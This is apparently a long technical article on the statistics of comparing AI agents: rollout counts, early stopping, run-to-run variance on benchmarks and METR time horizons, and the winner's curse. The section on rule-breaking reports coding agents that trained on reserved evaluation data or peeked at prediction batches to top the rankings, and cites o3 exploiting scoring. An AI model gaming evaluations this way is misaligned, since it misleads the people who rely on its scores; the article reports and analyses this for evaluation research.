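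When both agents attempt the same tasks, the comparison depends on how much the gap between them varies from task to task. Suppose the examiner tests both shopkeepers in several simulated towns. Agent A earns 100 dollars more on average, and the standard deviation of this advantage across towns is also 100 dollars. The standard deviation between runs in the same town is still 200 dollars for each agent. If each agent runs R times in each town, the number of towns needed is 7.85 × (10,000 + 80,000/R)/10,000.

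| Runs per town (R) | Towns needed | Rollouts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 71 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 |
| 4 | 24 | 96 |
| 8 | 16 | 128 |
| 16 | 12 | 192 |

With fewer than eight towns, no number of repeats is enough to separate the two agents. Repeats make sense if building a new town is expensive. If a new town costs as much as two rollouts of each agent, the cheapest design has four rollouts per town.

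Repeats also help when no new tasks are available and the gap varies little between tasks, which is common when the two candidates are similar. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared two versions of a model, trained from the same starting point, on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. The choice of problems contributed about a sixth as much standard error as the randomness in the models' answers, so averaging 36 answers per problem would cut the total standard error by about three quarters. Repeats add less information about a single agent's score if the agent tends to pass or fail a task every time. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs all passed or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

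If the examiner cares only about the tasks in the test, for example because the agent will do those exact jobs, the task term disappears and only repeats can reduce the noise. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. AutoVend used one frozen world, so its ranking may not hold in others.

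Even unlimited tasks from one benchmark may not be enough to separate two agents. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) proves that more tasks can't remove differences that come from the choice of benchmark, or from how well a model works with a particular surrounding program. If a model does unusually well on one benchmark, more tasks from that benchmark will only measure the unusual result more precisely. It is better to spread a fixed number of tasks over more benchmarks, as long as the benchmarks are similarly informative and require no extra resources to set up.

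### Pilots that miss the variance

The formula's accuracy depends on the variances put into it, and small pilots tend to underestimate them. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters* (Teare, Dimairo and colleagues, 2014) cites a review of clinical trials in which 80% of the reported endpoints varied more than the planners had assumed, and a quarter of the studies would have needed five times as many patients. Based on their own simulations, Teare and colleagues recommend a pilot of at least 70 subjects in total for a continuous outcome, and at least 120 for a yes-or-no outcome if both groups' rates are unknown.

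That may be more than the main test itself would need. Whitehead, Julious and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial*, instead choose the pilot size that minimizes the total size of pilot and trial. They recommend 15 subjects per group if the gap is half a standard deviation (as in the shop), 25 if it is a fifth, and 75 if it is a tenth or less. To allow for a pilot that underestimates the variance, they also describe replacing its variance with the upper end of an 80% one-sided confidence interval. This raises n in the shop from 63 to about 82 with 15 pilot rollouts per agent, and to about 110 with five.

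This correction assumes normally distributed returns, so it doesn't protect against rare, extreme results. Suppose each shopkeeper receives a bulk order worth an extra 2,000 dollars in 2% of its rollouts. The variance of each agent's return rises from 40,000 to 118,400, and n rises to 186. But a pilot with 15 rollouts per agent has a 55% chance of including no bulk orders. An examiner who then plans for 63 rollouts has less than a 40% chance of detecting the gap.

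Compounding returns are a more severe case. In the earlier example of a balance that swings by about 10% a day, half of the expected balance after 500 days comes from the best 1.3% of rollouts. Even the average of several hundred rollouts is then far from normally distributed, so the simple formula's estimate of about 600 rollouts is unreliable. An examiner who knows the shape of the distribution can use simulation instead, but resampling the pilot's returns can't produce extreme results that weren't in the pilot. Comparing average log balances is safer, if that answers the owner's question.

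The normal approximation can fail for pass-or-fail scores too. If an agent fails all of its 20 runs, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, although an agent with a 14% chance of success would also fail all 20 runs in about one test out of 20. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against relying on the central limit theorem (CLT), the basis for the approximation, with fewer than a few hundred data points. Exact methods for proportions are a better choice for small tests.

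### Stopping early

Checking results as they arrive and stopping once one agent is significantly ahead can save expensive rollouts, but it makes false positives much more common, because each check is another opportunity for chance to produce a large lead. In *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, Miller (2010) describes an experimenter who tests for 5% significance after every observation and gives up if no significant difference has appeared after 150. When there is no real difference, this experimenter will still find a significant one 26.1% of the time. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes that the false-positive rate approaches 100% if the number of observations is unlimited. Adding a few more rollouts because a planned test narrowly missed significance also raises the false-positive rate, though by less.

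Sequential tests allow the examiner to look after every rollout and still keep the false-positive rate at 5%. A simple one is N-SCORE, which Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) developed for comparing robot policies in *Beyond Binary Success*. The examiner scales all scores to between 0 and 1 and starts with an evidence value of 1. After each pair of rollouts, one by the new agent and one by the old, the examiner multiplies the evidence by

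1 + ξ × (new agent's score − old agent's score),

where ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that may depend only on earlier rollouts. If the evidence reaches 20, the examiner stops and declares the new agent better. When the new agent is in fact no better, the multiplier averages at most 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the test continues.

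With pass-or-fail scores and ξ = 0.5, the evidence rises by half when only the new agent passes, falls by half when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. Eight wins in a row for the new agent are enough to stop. With ξ = 1, five are enough, but a single loss would permanently reduce the evidence to zero.

N-SCORE needs scores with known limits, which a shop's balance doesn't have. If the examiner caps the balances at 3,000 dollars and scales them from 0 to 1, the difference between agents A and B is small compared with the range. Even with ξ = 1, the evidence would typically need about 105 rollouts per agent to reach 20, more than the 63 in the fixed test. Early stopping saves the most rollouts when the range is tight or the gap is much larger than the examiner planned for. On robot data, Snyder and colleagues report savings of up to 70% over tests of fixed size. They also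 found that scores with partial credit separated policies faster than pass-or-fail scores.

An evaluator who can set a maximum number of rollouts in advance can use a more powerful test. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one for pass-or-fail results, called STEP. It spreads the permitted 5% risk evenly over the planned trials and calculates beforehand which success counts justify stopping at each point. Two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 attempts, and STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 attempts each, depending on the planned maximum. The sample-size formula gives 20 for the same rates. Two other policies placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 attempts, and STEP reached no decision, as expected, because the formula gives about 490 attempts each for such a gap.

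Fixed-size tests can also be adapted to stop early. In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) calculate after each observation how likely the planned test is to end in a significant result if there is no difference between the agents in the remaining data. The experimenter stops when this probability is high enough, because the lead would then probably survive the remaining rollouts even if the agents were equally good.

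With any of these methods, the order of the results matters. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that test items should come in random order, and the evaluation framework Inspect does not randomize them by default. Running long tasks in parallel creates a similar problem, because failed runs may end early. Eight hours into a batch of 16-hour tasks, every finished rollout may be a failure. The examiner should therefore add results in the order the rollouts started and wait for the slow ones.

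### When the budget is too small

If the examiner can't afford n rollouts, the same formula gives the smallest gap that the test can detect with 80% power:

Δ = 2.8 × √((v_A + v_B)/n).

With ten rollouts per agent in the shop, this is about 250 dollars. The examiner should report this figure with the observed gap and its confidence interval, the number of tasks, the number of runs per task, and the stopping rule. Suppose agent A leads by 120 dollars after ten rollouts each. The 95% interval runs from about −70 to 310 dollars, so the test is inconclusive and doesn't show either that A is better or that the agents are equally good.

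A buyer who has to choose one of them anyway should take the one with the higher average, if they cost the same and there is no other evidence. When the true gap is 100 dollars, this rule picks the better agent about 87% of the time with ten rollouts each, and 95% of the time with 22. Choosing well takes far fewer rollouts than the 63 needed to support a public claim that one agent is better.

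## What repeated runs of AI agents show

The number of rollouts a comparison needs depends on how much an agent's results vary from run to run. In 2026, several research groups measured this variation by running the same agents repeatedly on the same tasks. They found that single runs often aren't enough to rank similar agents, but they collected much less evidence about the effect of task length.

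### Ten runs of the same benchmark

Published scores for coding agents usually estimate pass@1, the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds, and most researchers make only one attempt per task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* describes an experiment that measured how much such scores vary by running twelve agents ten times each on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 rollouts. The agents combined three models with two surrounding programs and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words.

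The gap between an agent's best and worst score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent averaged 23.9%, for example, but a single run could have given a score as low as 21.4% or as high as 26.4%. The standard deviations were 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Ten normally distributed scores typically span about three standard deviations, so chance explains these gaps, and more runs would probably have widened them.

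Repeated runs differed even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always choose the most likely word. Rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can change a word, so the standard deviations were still 1.0 to 1.8 points. Lowering the temperature can also change an agent's ability. With one of the surrounding programs, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its usual temperature but only 20.4% at zero. An examiner who lowers the temperature to get steadier scores may therefore test a worse policy without getting steadier scores.

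Averaging over 500 problems hides most of the noise in individual outcomes. If that noise is independent across problems, a standard deviation of 1.5 points in the average implies a mean variance of about 0.11 between runs of the same problem, out of a maximum of 0.25 for a pass-or-fail score. With the other surrounding program, DeepSWE-preview solved on average 34.4% of the problems per attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so its results varied between attempts on more than a third of the problems.

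Each run in the paper's sample-size recommendations is a complete pass through the benchmark's 500 problems. Detecting a two-point improvement takes nine runs, or 4,500 rollouts per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 runs, or 18,000 rollouts per agent. These numbers apply only to those same 500 problems.

### Fifty-two runs of one task

A company that wants an agent for one particular job can't average over 500 problems. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this situation in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to improve it in at most 40 experiments. The score is the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agents never saw. The starting program scored 0.7148.

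Three agents worked with two models each, and each of these six pairings did the task 52 times. After a few runs that broke the rules were excluded, the median pairing's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107. The average scores of the best and worst pairings were 0.0095 apart, so two runs of one pairing typically differed more than those averages did. Scoring noise was about 0.0005, and retraining the same finished program changed its score by about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from the agents delivering different programs. Within pairings, runs that used more of their computing budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55, but this doesn't prove that more computing would have improved the other runs.

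Three runs each were not enough to rank the agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared every possible set of three runs from one pairing with every set of three from another pairing on the same model, and the weaker pairing won 28% to 44% of the time. They then ran the three agents another 52 times each on a larger model, GLM-5.3, to compare it with the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash. The number of runs needed depends heavily on the question:

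| Question | Difference in score | Difference in standard deviations | Runs of each needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agents improve the starting program? | 0.0277 | 2.7 | not calculated |
| Is the larger model better? | 0.0091 | 0.9 | 21 |
| Do the best and worst agents differ on GLM-5.3? | 0.0067 | 0.6 | 39 |
| Do the best and worst agents differ on GLM-5.3 Flash? | 0.0039 | 0.4 | 113 |

The larger model's advantage was 7.1 standard errors, which leaves little doubt that it is real. But a team that ran each model once would have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time. The figures of 39 and 113 may be too low, because Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka picked the largest gaps after seeing the results, and luck probably widened them.

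More runs of one task also can't show whether a ranking holds elsewhere. The agents had tuned their programs on flights from 2006, and the hidden flights came from the same year. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same programs on a million flights from 2007, only a third of the improvement remained. The spread between pairings fell to 0.0021 and the standard deviation to 0.0060, so the standard deviation was now almost three times the spread. Within a pairing, the rank correlation between programs' scores in the two years was only 0.38, so much of what made one run better than another on the 2006 flights helped little on the 2007 flights.

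A buyer who needs one good program has an easier task than one choosing between agents. Keeping the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules, raised the median score on the hidden 2006 flights by 0.0081 over a single attempt. The buyer benefits from a better program even if it came from a lucky run, but that luck doesn't improve the agent's next run.

### Rule-breaking at the top of the ranking

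Ten of the 312 runs in the six pairings broke the task's data rules. Five trained their program on a labeled set of flights that the rules reserved for evaluation, and scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. The other five calculated features from the whole batch of flights they were predicting, and scored between 0.7116 and 0.8036. The seven highest scores all came from these ten runs, and the best run that followed the rules scored 0.7695.

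Someone who picked ten of the 312 runs at random and kept the highest-scoring one would have about a 20% chance of keeping one of those seven. With 50 runs, the chance would be about 70%. Repeating runs reduces the effect of luck on the average score, but it also makes the top score more likely to come from a run that broke the rules.

Rule-breaking can also change which agent has the best average. On GLM-5.3 Flash, the agent Hermes averaged 0.7427 over all its runs and OpenCode averaged 0.7417. Without the rule-breaking runs, Hermes fell to 0.7379 and OpenCode to 0.7400, which would put OpenCode first on a leaderboard, though the gap between the agents is well within the noise in both cases.

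A hidden test didn't catch these runs. None of them had seen the hidden flights, and the runs that trained on the evaluation set probably did predict better, because they had extra data from the right year. Runs that broke the rules also took most of the top ten places on the 2007 flights. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found them by tracing how each delivered program used its data, and they recommend rejecting such runs before comparing any scores.

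Long tasks may make this problem worse. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite SpecBench, a benchmark of long coding tasks in which the gap between agents' scores on visible and hidden tests grew with task size. They also cite METR's evaluation of the model o3, where 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks exploited the scoring. Counting those attempts as successes would have put o3 well above human experts.

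### Steady totals and unsteady tasks

Repeated runs don't always change a ranking. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models as phone assistants that read images and use more than 500 software tools. The models attempted 258 scenarios, averaging between 28 and 55 steps. Across repeated complete rollouts, the success rate had a standard deviation below 1.3 percentage points. Success rates ranged from 11.6% for the smallest model to 48.8% for Claude 4.5 Opus, so one run was enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to rank Claude 4.5 Opus above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 48.1%.

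An agent's average score can stay nearly the same from run to run even when its results on many individual tasks change. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) ran web-browsing agents three times on each task. On 187 shopping tasks, a simple agent based on GPT-5.4-mini averaged 38.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. But it passed 46.5% of the tasks at least once and only 27.8% all three times, so its result changed on about 19% of them. The same agent with Gemini 3 Flash had a larger standard deviation, 1.9 points, although its result changed on only 12% of the tasks.

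With enough tasks, changes in opposite directions cancel in the total. Three totals are also too few to measure a standard deviation well, which may explain why the less consistent model had the steadier total. In a benchmark with only a few long tasks, the changes cancel less, and the tasks may not be typical.

### Few long tasks and wide intervals

The main weakness in METR's estimates for the strongest models is a shortage of long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1*, the version of its test suite released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

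Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on this suite, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says the interval is wide because the suite had few very long tasks and the model was near the limit of what it could measure. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, there is little evidence about the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%.

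The interval combines uncertainty about tasks with noise between runs. To calculate it, METR repeatedly resamples task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time. A wide interval therefore doesn't mean that the same model would get a very different result if it repeated the same tasks.

METR has tested something close to that. When it moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the same 170 tasks with both the old and the new software. The time horizons, in minutes, were:

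| Model | Old software | New software | 95% interval with old software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 4.2 to 18.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 29 to 94 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 49 to 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | 56 to 247 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 104 to 1,285 |

The two estimates differ by at most about a third. For Claude Opus 4.5 they differ by only 7%, although its interval spans a factor of 12. Some of the differences also come from the change in software rather than luck, since GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old version. Noise between runs therefore accounts for a small part of the width of these intervals.

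Changing the tasks has a much larger effect. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 4.4 times its estimated time horizon to 2.3 times. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR left out the 15% of tasks that are public, mostly because these included five AI research tasks on which the model had scored highly.

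When each length range contains only a few tasks, longer tasks can look easier than shorter ones. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a commenter noted that the model succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks that take people 2 to 4 hours, but on about half of those that take 4 to 16 hours.

The curve adds another kind of error. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks and could fall more steeply. The task lengths are also uncertain. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of estimated lengths are within a factor of four.

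Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so increasing a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

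Comparisons between models can be more reliable than the separate intervals suggest, because all the models attempt the same tasks. If the long tasks happen to be too easy, every model will look better than it is. In another LessWrong discussion, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a commenter who writes as part of METR argues that differences between models are generally significant for this reason. The argument is weaker when one model is unusually good at a few tasks. On four of the five AI research tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%, so a different selection of tasks would have changed the gap between them.

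METR changed its tests again in November 2026, when it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. More long tasks should help narrow the intervals, as they did in January, but the lengths of these tasks are again estimates.

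The open-ended tasks may add a new source of noise, because people judge the results and can disagree about the same work. In one of these tasks, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. If designs are scored only as useful or not, a task like this can't separate the models, however often they repeat it.

### Does the noise grow with task length?

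*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* suggests that repeated runs of an agent diverge early. The KTH researchers compared pairs of runs on the same problem and found that the first differing token typically came within the first 1% of the run. For DeepSWE-preview with one of the agent programs, the median position of that token was 5th at the model's usual temperature and 56th at temperature zero. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens and then described their next step in slightly different words. One run looked for the relevant code in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

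The paper infers from such examples that longer runs vary more, because an early difference has more time to grow. But it doesn't compare the variance of short and long tasks, and it lists longer tasks as future work. Early differences are as common in short runs as in long ones, and two runs can take different routes to the same result. The variance of a pass-or-fail score also can't keep growing with task length, because it falls once the success rate drops below half.

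Khanal and colleagues divided their 396 tasks into four groups by how long they take a human. Each of ten models attempted every task three times with each of two surrounding programs, which gave 23,392 completed episodes. They then calculated a *variance amplification factor*, the variance of success rates on tasks longer than 30 minutes divided by the variance on shorter tasks. The factor was between 2.37 and 2.60 for the four strongest models and between 0.26 and 1.26 for the other six. They conclude that a high factor is a sign of capability.

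Although they present the factor as a measure of variation between runs, they calculate the variance across tasks. If an agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, this variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share that it passes. An agent that passed the same 94% of short tasks and the same 83% of long tasks every time would have no noise between runs at all, but its factor would be 2.5. Tasks with mixed results lower the variance somewhat. The average success rates alone are enough to predict the reported factors quite well:

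| Model | Passes, up to 30 minutes | Passes, over 30 minutes | Ratio of p(1 − p) | Reported factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.44 | 2.60 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.24 | 2.49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.82 | 2.48 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.35 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral 24B | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 1.01 | 0.98 |
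| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.31 | 0.26 |

The strong models have high factors because their success rates fall from near 100% toward 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest, while the weak models have low factors because theirs fall toward zero. The factor therefore adds little information to the averages, and it doesn't show that long tasks make an agent less consistent.

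The success rates are more useful for selection because they show how the gaps between models changed with task length. On tasks of up to five minutes, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B did about the same, passing 74.7% and 75.8%. On tasks of two hours or more, Llama passed 54.5% and Qwen only 34.3%, while the 95% intervals stayed at about nine points on either side. The gap between the two weakest models closed instead. Mistral Nemo led Llama 3.1 8B by 28 points on the shortest tasks, but both passed 8.1% of the longest.

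The standard deviation of the ten models' success rates rose from 22 percentage points on the shortest tasks to 28 on the longest, while the average margin of error rose from about 7 points to 8. By this rough comparison of spread with error, the long tasks ranked the models at least as well as the short ones, even though the models passed fewer of them.

These comparisons are between different tasks, so the differences in results may not be due to length. Document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, but software tasks that take people the same time need 15 to 25. Khanal and colleagues also stopped any run that used 120,000 input tokens, a limit that long tasks are more likely to reach. In an earlier trial, three free models ran out of their daily quotas after the short tasks but before the long ones, which inflated their success rates by up to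 15%.

Hajimiri and colleagues kept the tasks the same but raised the agent's limit from 10 steps to 15. They tested this on four websites, with and without a program that shortened the page text. The standard deviation between runs rose in three of the eight comparisons and fell in five. With three runs per setting, these figures are too rough to rule out a moderate increase, and a higher step limit isn't the same as a longer task.

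Long business simulations are better for measuring the effect of length because they give a balance for every simulated day. In AutoVend, the vending-machine simulation by Shi and colleagues, the standard deviations after 180 days were between 13% and 29% of average profit for the three models discussed earlier. In the flight-delay task, the standard deviation was almost 40% of the average improvement. So a task with hundreds or thousands of tool calls doesn't necessarily have noisier results than a much smaller one, although AutoVend's frozen world removed some of the luck a real business would have.

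AutoVend has three runs per model and the original Vending-Bench has five, too few to show how variance grows with task length. When the task length doubles, the variance of an agent's total returns should double if each day's luck is independent, quadruple if luck affects every day of a run equally, and rise about eightfold if every shock permanently changes daily returns. If total returns are roughly normal, distinguishing a doubling from an eightfold increase with 80% power would take about 20 runs at each length. Distinguishing a doubling from a fourfold increase would take about 70.

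## How much of the winner's score is luck

Repeated runs show how far apart the candidates' scores are and how much each score would change on a rerun. An examiner can use these two figures to work out how much of the winner's score is luck.

### The size of the optimizer's curse

Assume that the candidates' expected returns are normally distributed around a mean m. Their standard deviation is the *true spread*, τ. Each score adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard error e, so the variance of the scores is τ² + e². The share of this variance that comes from true differences between candidates is the *reliability*:

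reliability = τ²/(τ² + e²).

An examiner who could plot true value against score for a very large number of candidates would find that the best-fitting line has a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the scores. The noise has no connection with the true values, so the covariance is τ² and the slope is the reliability. With normal distributions, the average true value at each score lies exactly on this line:

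expected true value = m + reliability × (score − m).

The formula also applies to the candidate with the highest score. If the examiner knows m, τ and e, the other candidates' scores add no information about the winner's true value.

The highest of 20 independent normal values is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. For 20 candidates with a true spread of 2 points, the results are:

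| | Standard error 1 | Standard error 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of scores | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Reliability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Winner's score, above the mean | 4.18 | 8.35 |
| Winner's true value, above the mean | 3.34 | 1.67 |
| Luck in the winner's score | 0.84 | 6.68 |

The noisier test makes the winner look twice as good, but the winner is really only half as good.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this kind of prediction on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions. Hu and Tang picked the version that scored best on one set of questions, tested it on another set, and compared its lead over the round's average on the two sets. Across nine settings and 8 to 256 selection questions, the normal formula predicted the share of the lead that remained with an average error of 0.064.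 It overestimated this share when a few rewrites were disastrous, because the true values were then far from normally distributed. With 16 selection questions, the winner kept between 1% and 51% of its lead.

In this calculation, e should include only the luck that differs between candidates. If all the candidates face the same easy questions, their scores rise together and the ranking doesn't change.

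The curse can also affect a single candidate if the examiner accepts it only when it beats the current agent. Hu and Tang give the example of a change that makes an agent worse by exactly one standard error. It passes the test 16% of the time, and in those cases it appears to improve the agent by about half a standard error.

The overstatement also depends on the gaps between the candidates. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three candidates whose true values are equally far apart and whose scores have a standard error of 1. If the candidates are equally good, so that the choice between them doesn't matter, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 on average. The overstatement falls to 0.54 when neighboring candidates are 1 apart and to 0.21 when they are 2 apart, while the chance of picking the best candidate rises from 33% to 73% and then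 92%. These figures replace those in the 2006 paper, where a simulation error made the overstatement seem to shrink much faster as the gaps grew.

### When longer tasks reward more luck

Take 20 shopkeepers whose average daily profits have a true spread of one dollar, with 20 dollars of independent noise each day. The examiner runs each of them once:

| Days | True spread | Standard error | Reliability | Winner's lead over the average score | Winner's true lead |
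|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 | $200 | 0.20 | $418 | $84 |
| 400 | $400 | $400 | 0.50 | $1,056 | $528 |
| 1,600 | $1,600 | $800 | 0.80 | $3,341 | $2,673 |

Luck makes up 80% of the winner's lead after 100 days but only 20% after 1,600. The dollar amount due to luck still doubles, from $334 to $668, so an owner who uses the winner's score as a profit forecast will be further off after the longer test, even though they will have picked a better shopkeeper.

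The result reverses if the shopkeepers differ only in the contracts they sign in the first week, because the true spread stays at 100 dollars however long the test runs. Extending the test from 100 days to 400 raises the winner's apparent lead from 418 dollars to 770 but lowers its true lead from 84 to 45. A longer test also lowers reliability when the shopkeepers have steady advantages but every shock to daily profit is permanent. Between 100 and 400 days, the true spread quadruples but the noise grows eightfold, so a reliability of 0.20 falls to 0.06.

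Luck makes up a larger share of the winner's score on longer tasks if the standard error grows faster with task length than the spread of the policies' true average scores, and a smaller share if it grows more slowly. The share levels off if a single random choice, such as the town, affects every day of a run. It rises with length on pass-or-fail tasks that nearly every policy fails.

### Why the top score can still be the right choice

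Gelman (2026), a statistician, writes in a blog post that the optimizer's curse is that a naive estimate of the result is too optimistic, not that the optimizer makes bad decisions. If the curse only makes the winner's score too high, it may seem irrelevant to the choice between policies.

The objection is correct when all the candidates have equally noisy scores and the examiner has no other reason to expect one to be better than another. Shrinking every score toward the same mean by the same factor leaves the order unchanged, so the top scorer still has the highest expected return. Even with a reliability of 0.2, the top scorer among the 20 candidates is on average 1.67 points better than a candidate picked at random.

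The top scorer is still the best choice among the candidates, but its score overstates how much better it is, and many decisions depend on that difference. Suppose that an average candidate is already running the shop and that replacing it is worthwhile only for a gain of more than 3 points. In the noisy test, the winner appears to be 8.35 points better, so the owner switches. The expected improvement is only 1.67 points, so the owner should have kept the current agent. In the quieter test, the winner's apparent lead is half as large, but the expected improvement is more than 3 points, so the switch is worth making.

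### Selection for variance

Picking the top score is no longer the best rule when some candidates' scores are noisier than others. Suppose ten shopkeepers are steady and ten are erratic, and all have an expected balance of 1,000 dollars. The standard deviation of a single run is 200 dollars for the steady ones and 400 for the erratic ones. If the examiner runs each shopkeeper once, an erratic one has the top score about 89% of the time. This advantage disappears when there is only one shopkeeper of each kind and the noise is symmetric, because each then wins half the time.

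*The best cause will disappoint you*, a blog post by titotal, simulates this effect with charities instead of agents. The true effects of 30 charities had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The estimates had a standard error of 50 for half of the charities, which gives a reliability of 0.8, and 200 for the other half, which gives 0.2. The highest estimate belonged to one of the less certain charities 93% of the time, although they were no better on average. Picking the highest estimate from the more certain half saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest from the less certain half, and more than picking the highest overall.

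When titotal multiplied each estimate by its own reliability, an uncertain charity needed an estimate four times as high as a well-measured charity's to rank equally. A well-measured charity was then chosen about 90% of the time. The choice between the two front-runners was right about 75% of the time, compared with about 30% before the adjustment.

An evaluator should not compare agents by their average scores alone if one was tested once and another fifty times. The same is true when every agent gets the same number of rollouts but some agents' returns vary more. A risky policy has noisier scores than a careful one, so picking the top scorer from many policies with few rollouts each tends to select risky policies.

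If the examiner doesn't know which scores are noisy, a candidate with a higher score can have a lower expected true value. Suppose the candidates' true values have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the scores have a standard error of 1 point for half of the candidates and 4 points for the other half. A candidate that scores 4.5 points above the mean has an expected true value 1.72 points above it. For a candidate that scores 7 points above the mean, the expected true value is only 1.60 points above it, because a score that high almost certainly comes from the noisier half.

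Denrell and Liu argued in 2012 that extreme performers may not be the most able. In one of their models, described in the blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, agents of different skill go through repeated trials in which each success makes the next more likely. The agents with the most successes were less skilled on average than those with somewhat fewer. Highly skilled agents depend less on luck, but they are rare, so moderately skilled agents who had a lucky start outnumber them at the top. Long tasks can work like this when early success makes later success more likely, as in a shop that reinvests its profits.

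The blog post also describes data on 49,000 Swedish men. Their cognitive test scores rose with earnings up to about 600,000 kronor a year, then leveled off and dipped slightly among the highest earners. This fits the model, but family connections, motivation and social skills could produce a similar curve.

Very large strokes of luck cause a related problem. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated 50 firms with either high or low skill and replaced the worst-performing tenth with new firms in every period. When each firm kept the same luck for life and the luck was normally distributed, the share of highly skilled firms rose over time. When the luck came from a distribution with very long tails, the share rose at first but then fell almost to its starting level of one half. When firms drew new luck every period, highly skilled firms prevailed with either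 distribution.

Their model covers repeated rounds of selection rather than longer tasks, but the explanation also applies to a single contest. If the noise is occasionally enormous, an enormous score mostly reflects noise. Shrinking all scores by the same factor therefore leaves the highest ones too high.

### Rare gains and rare losses

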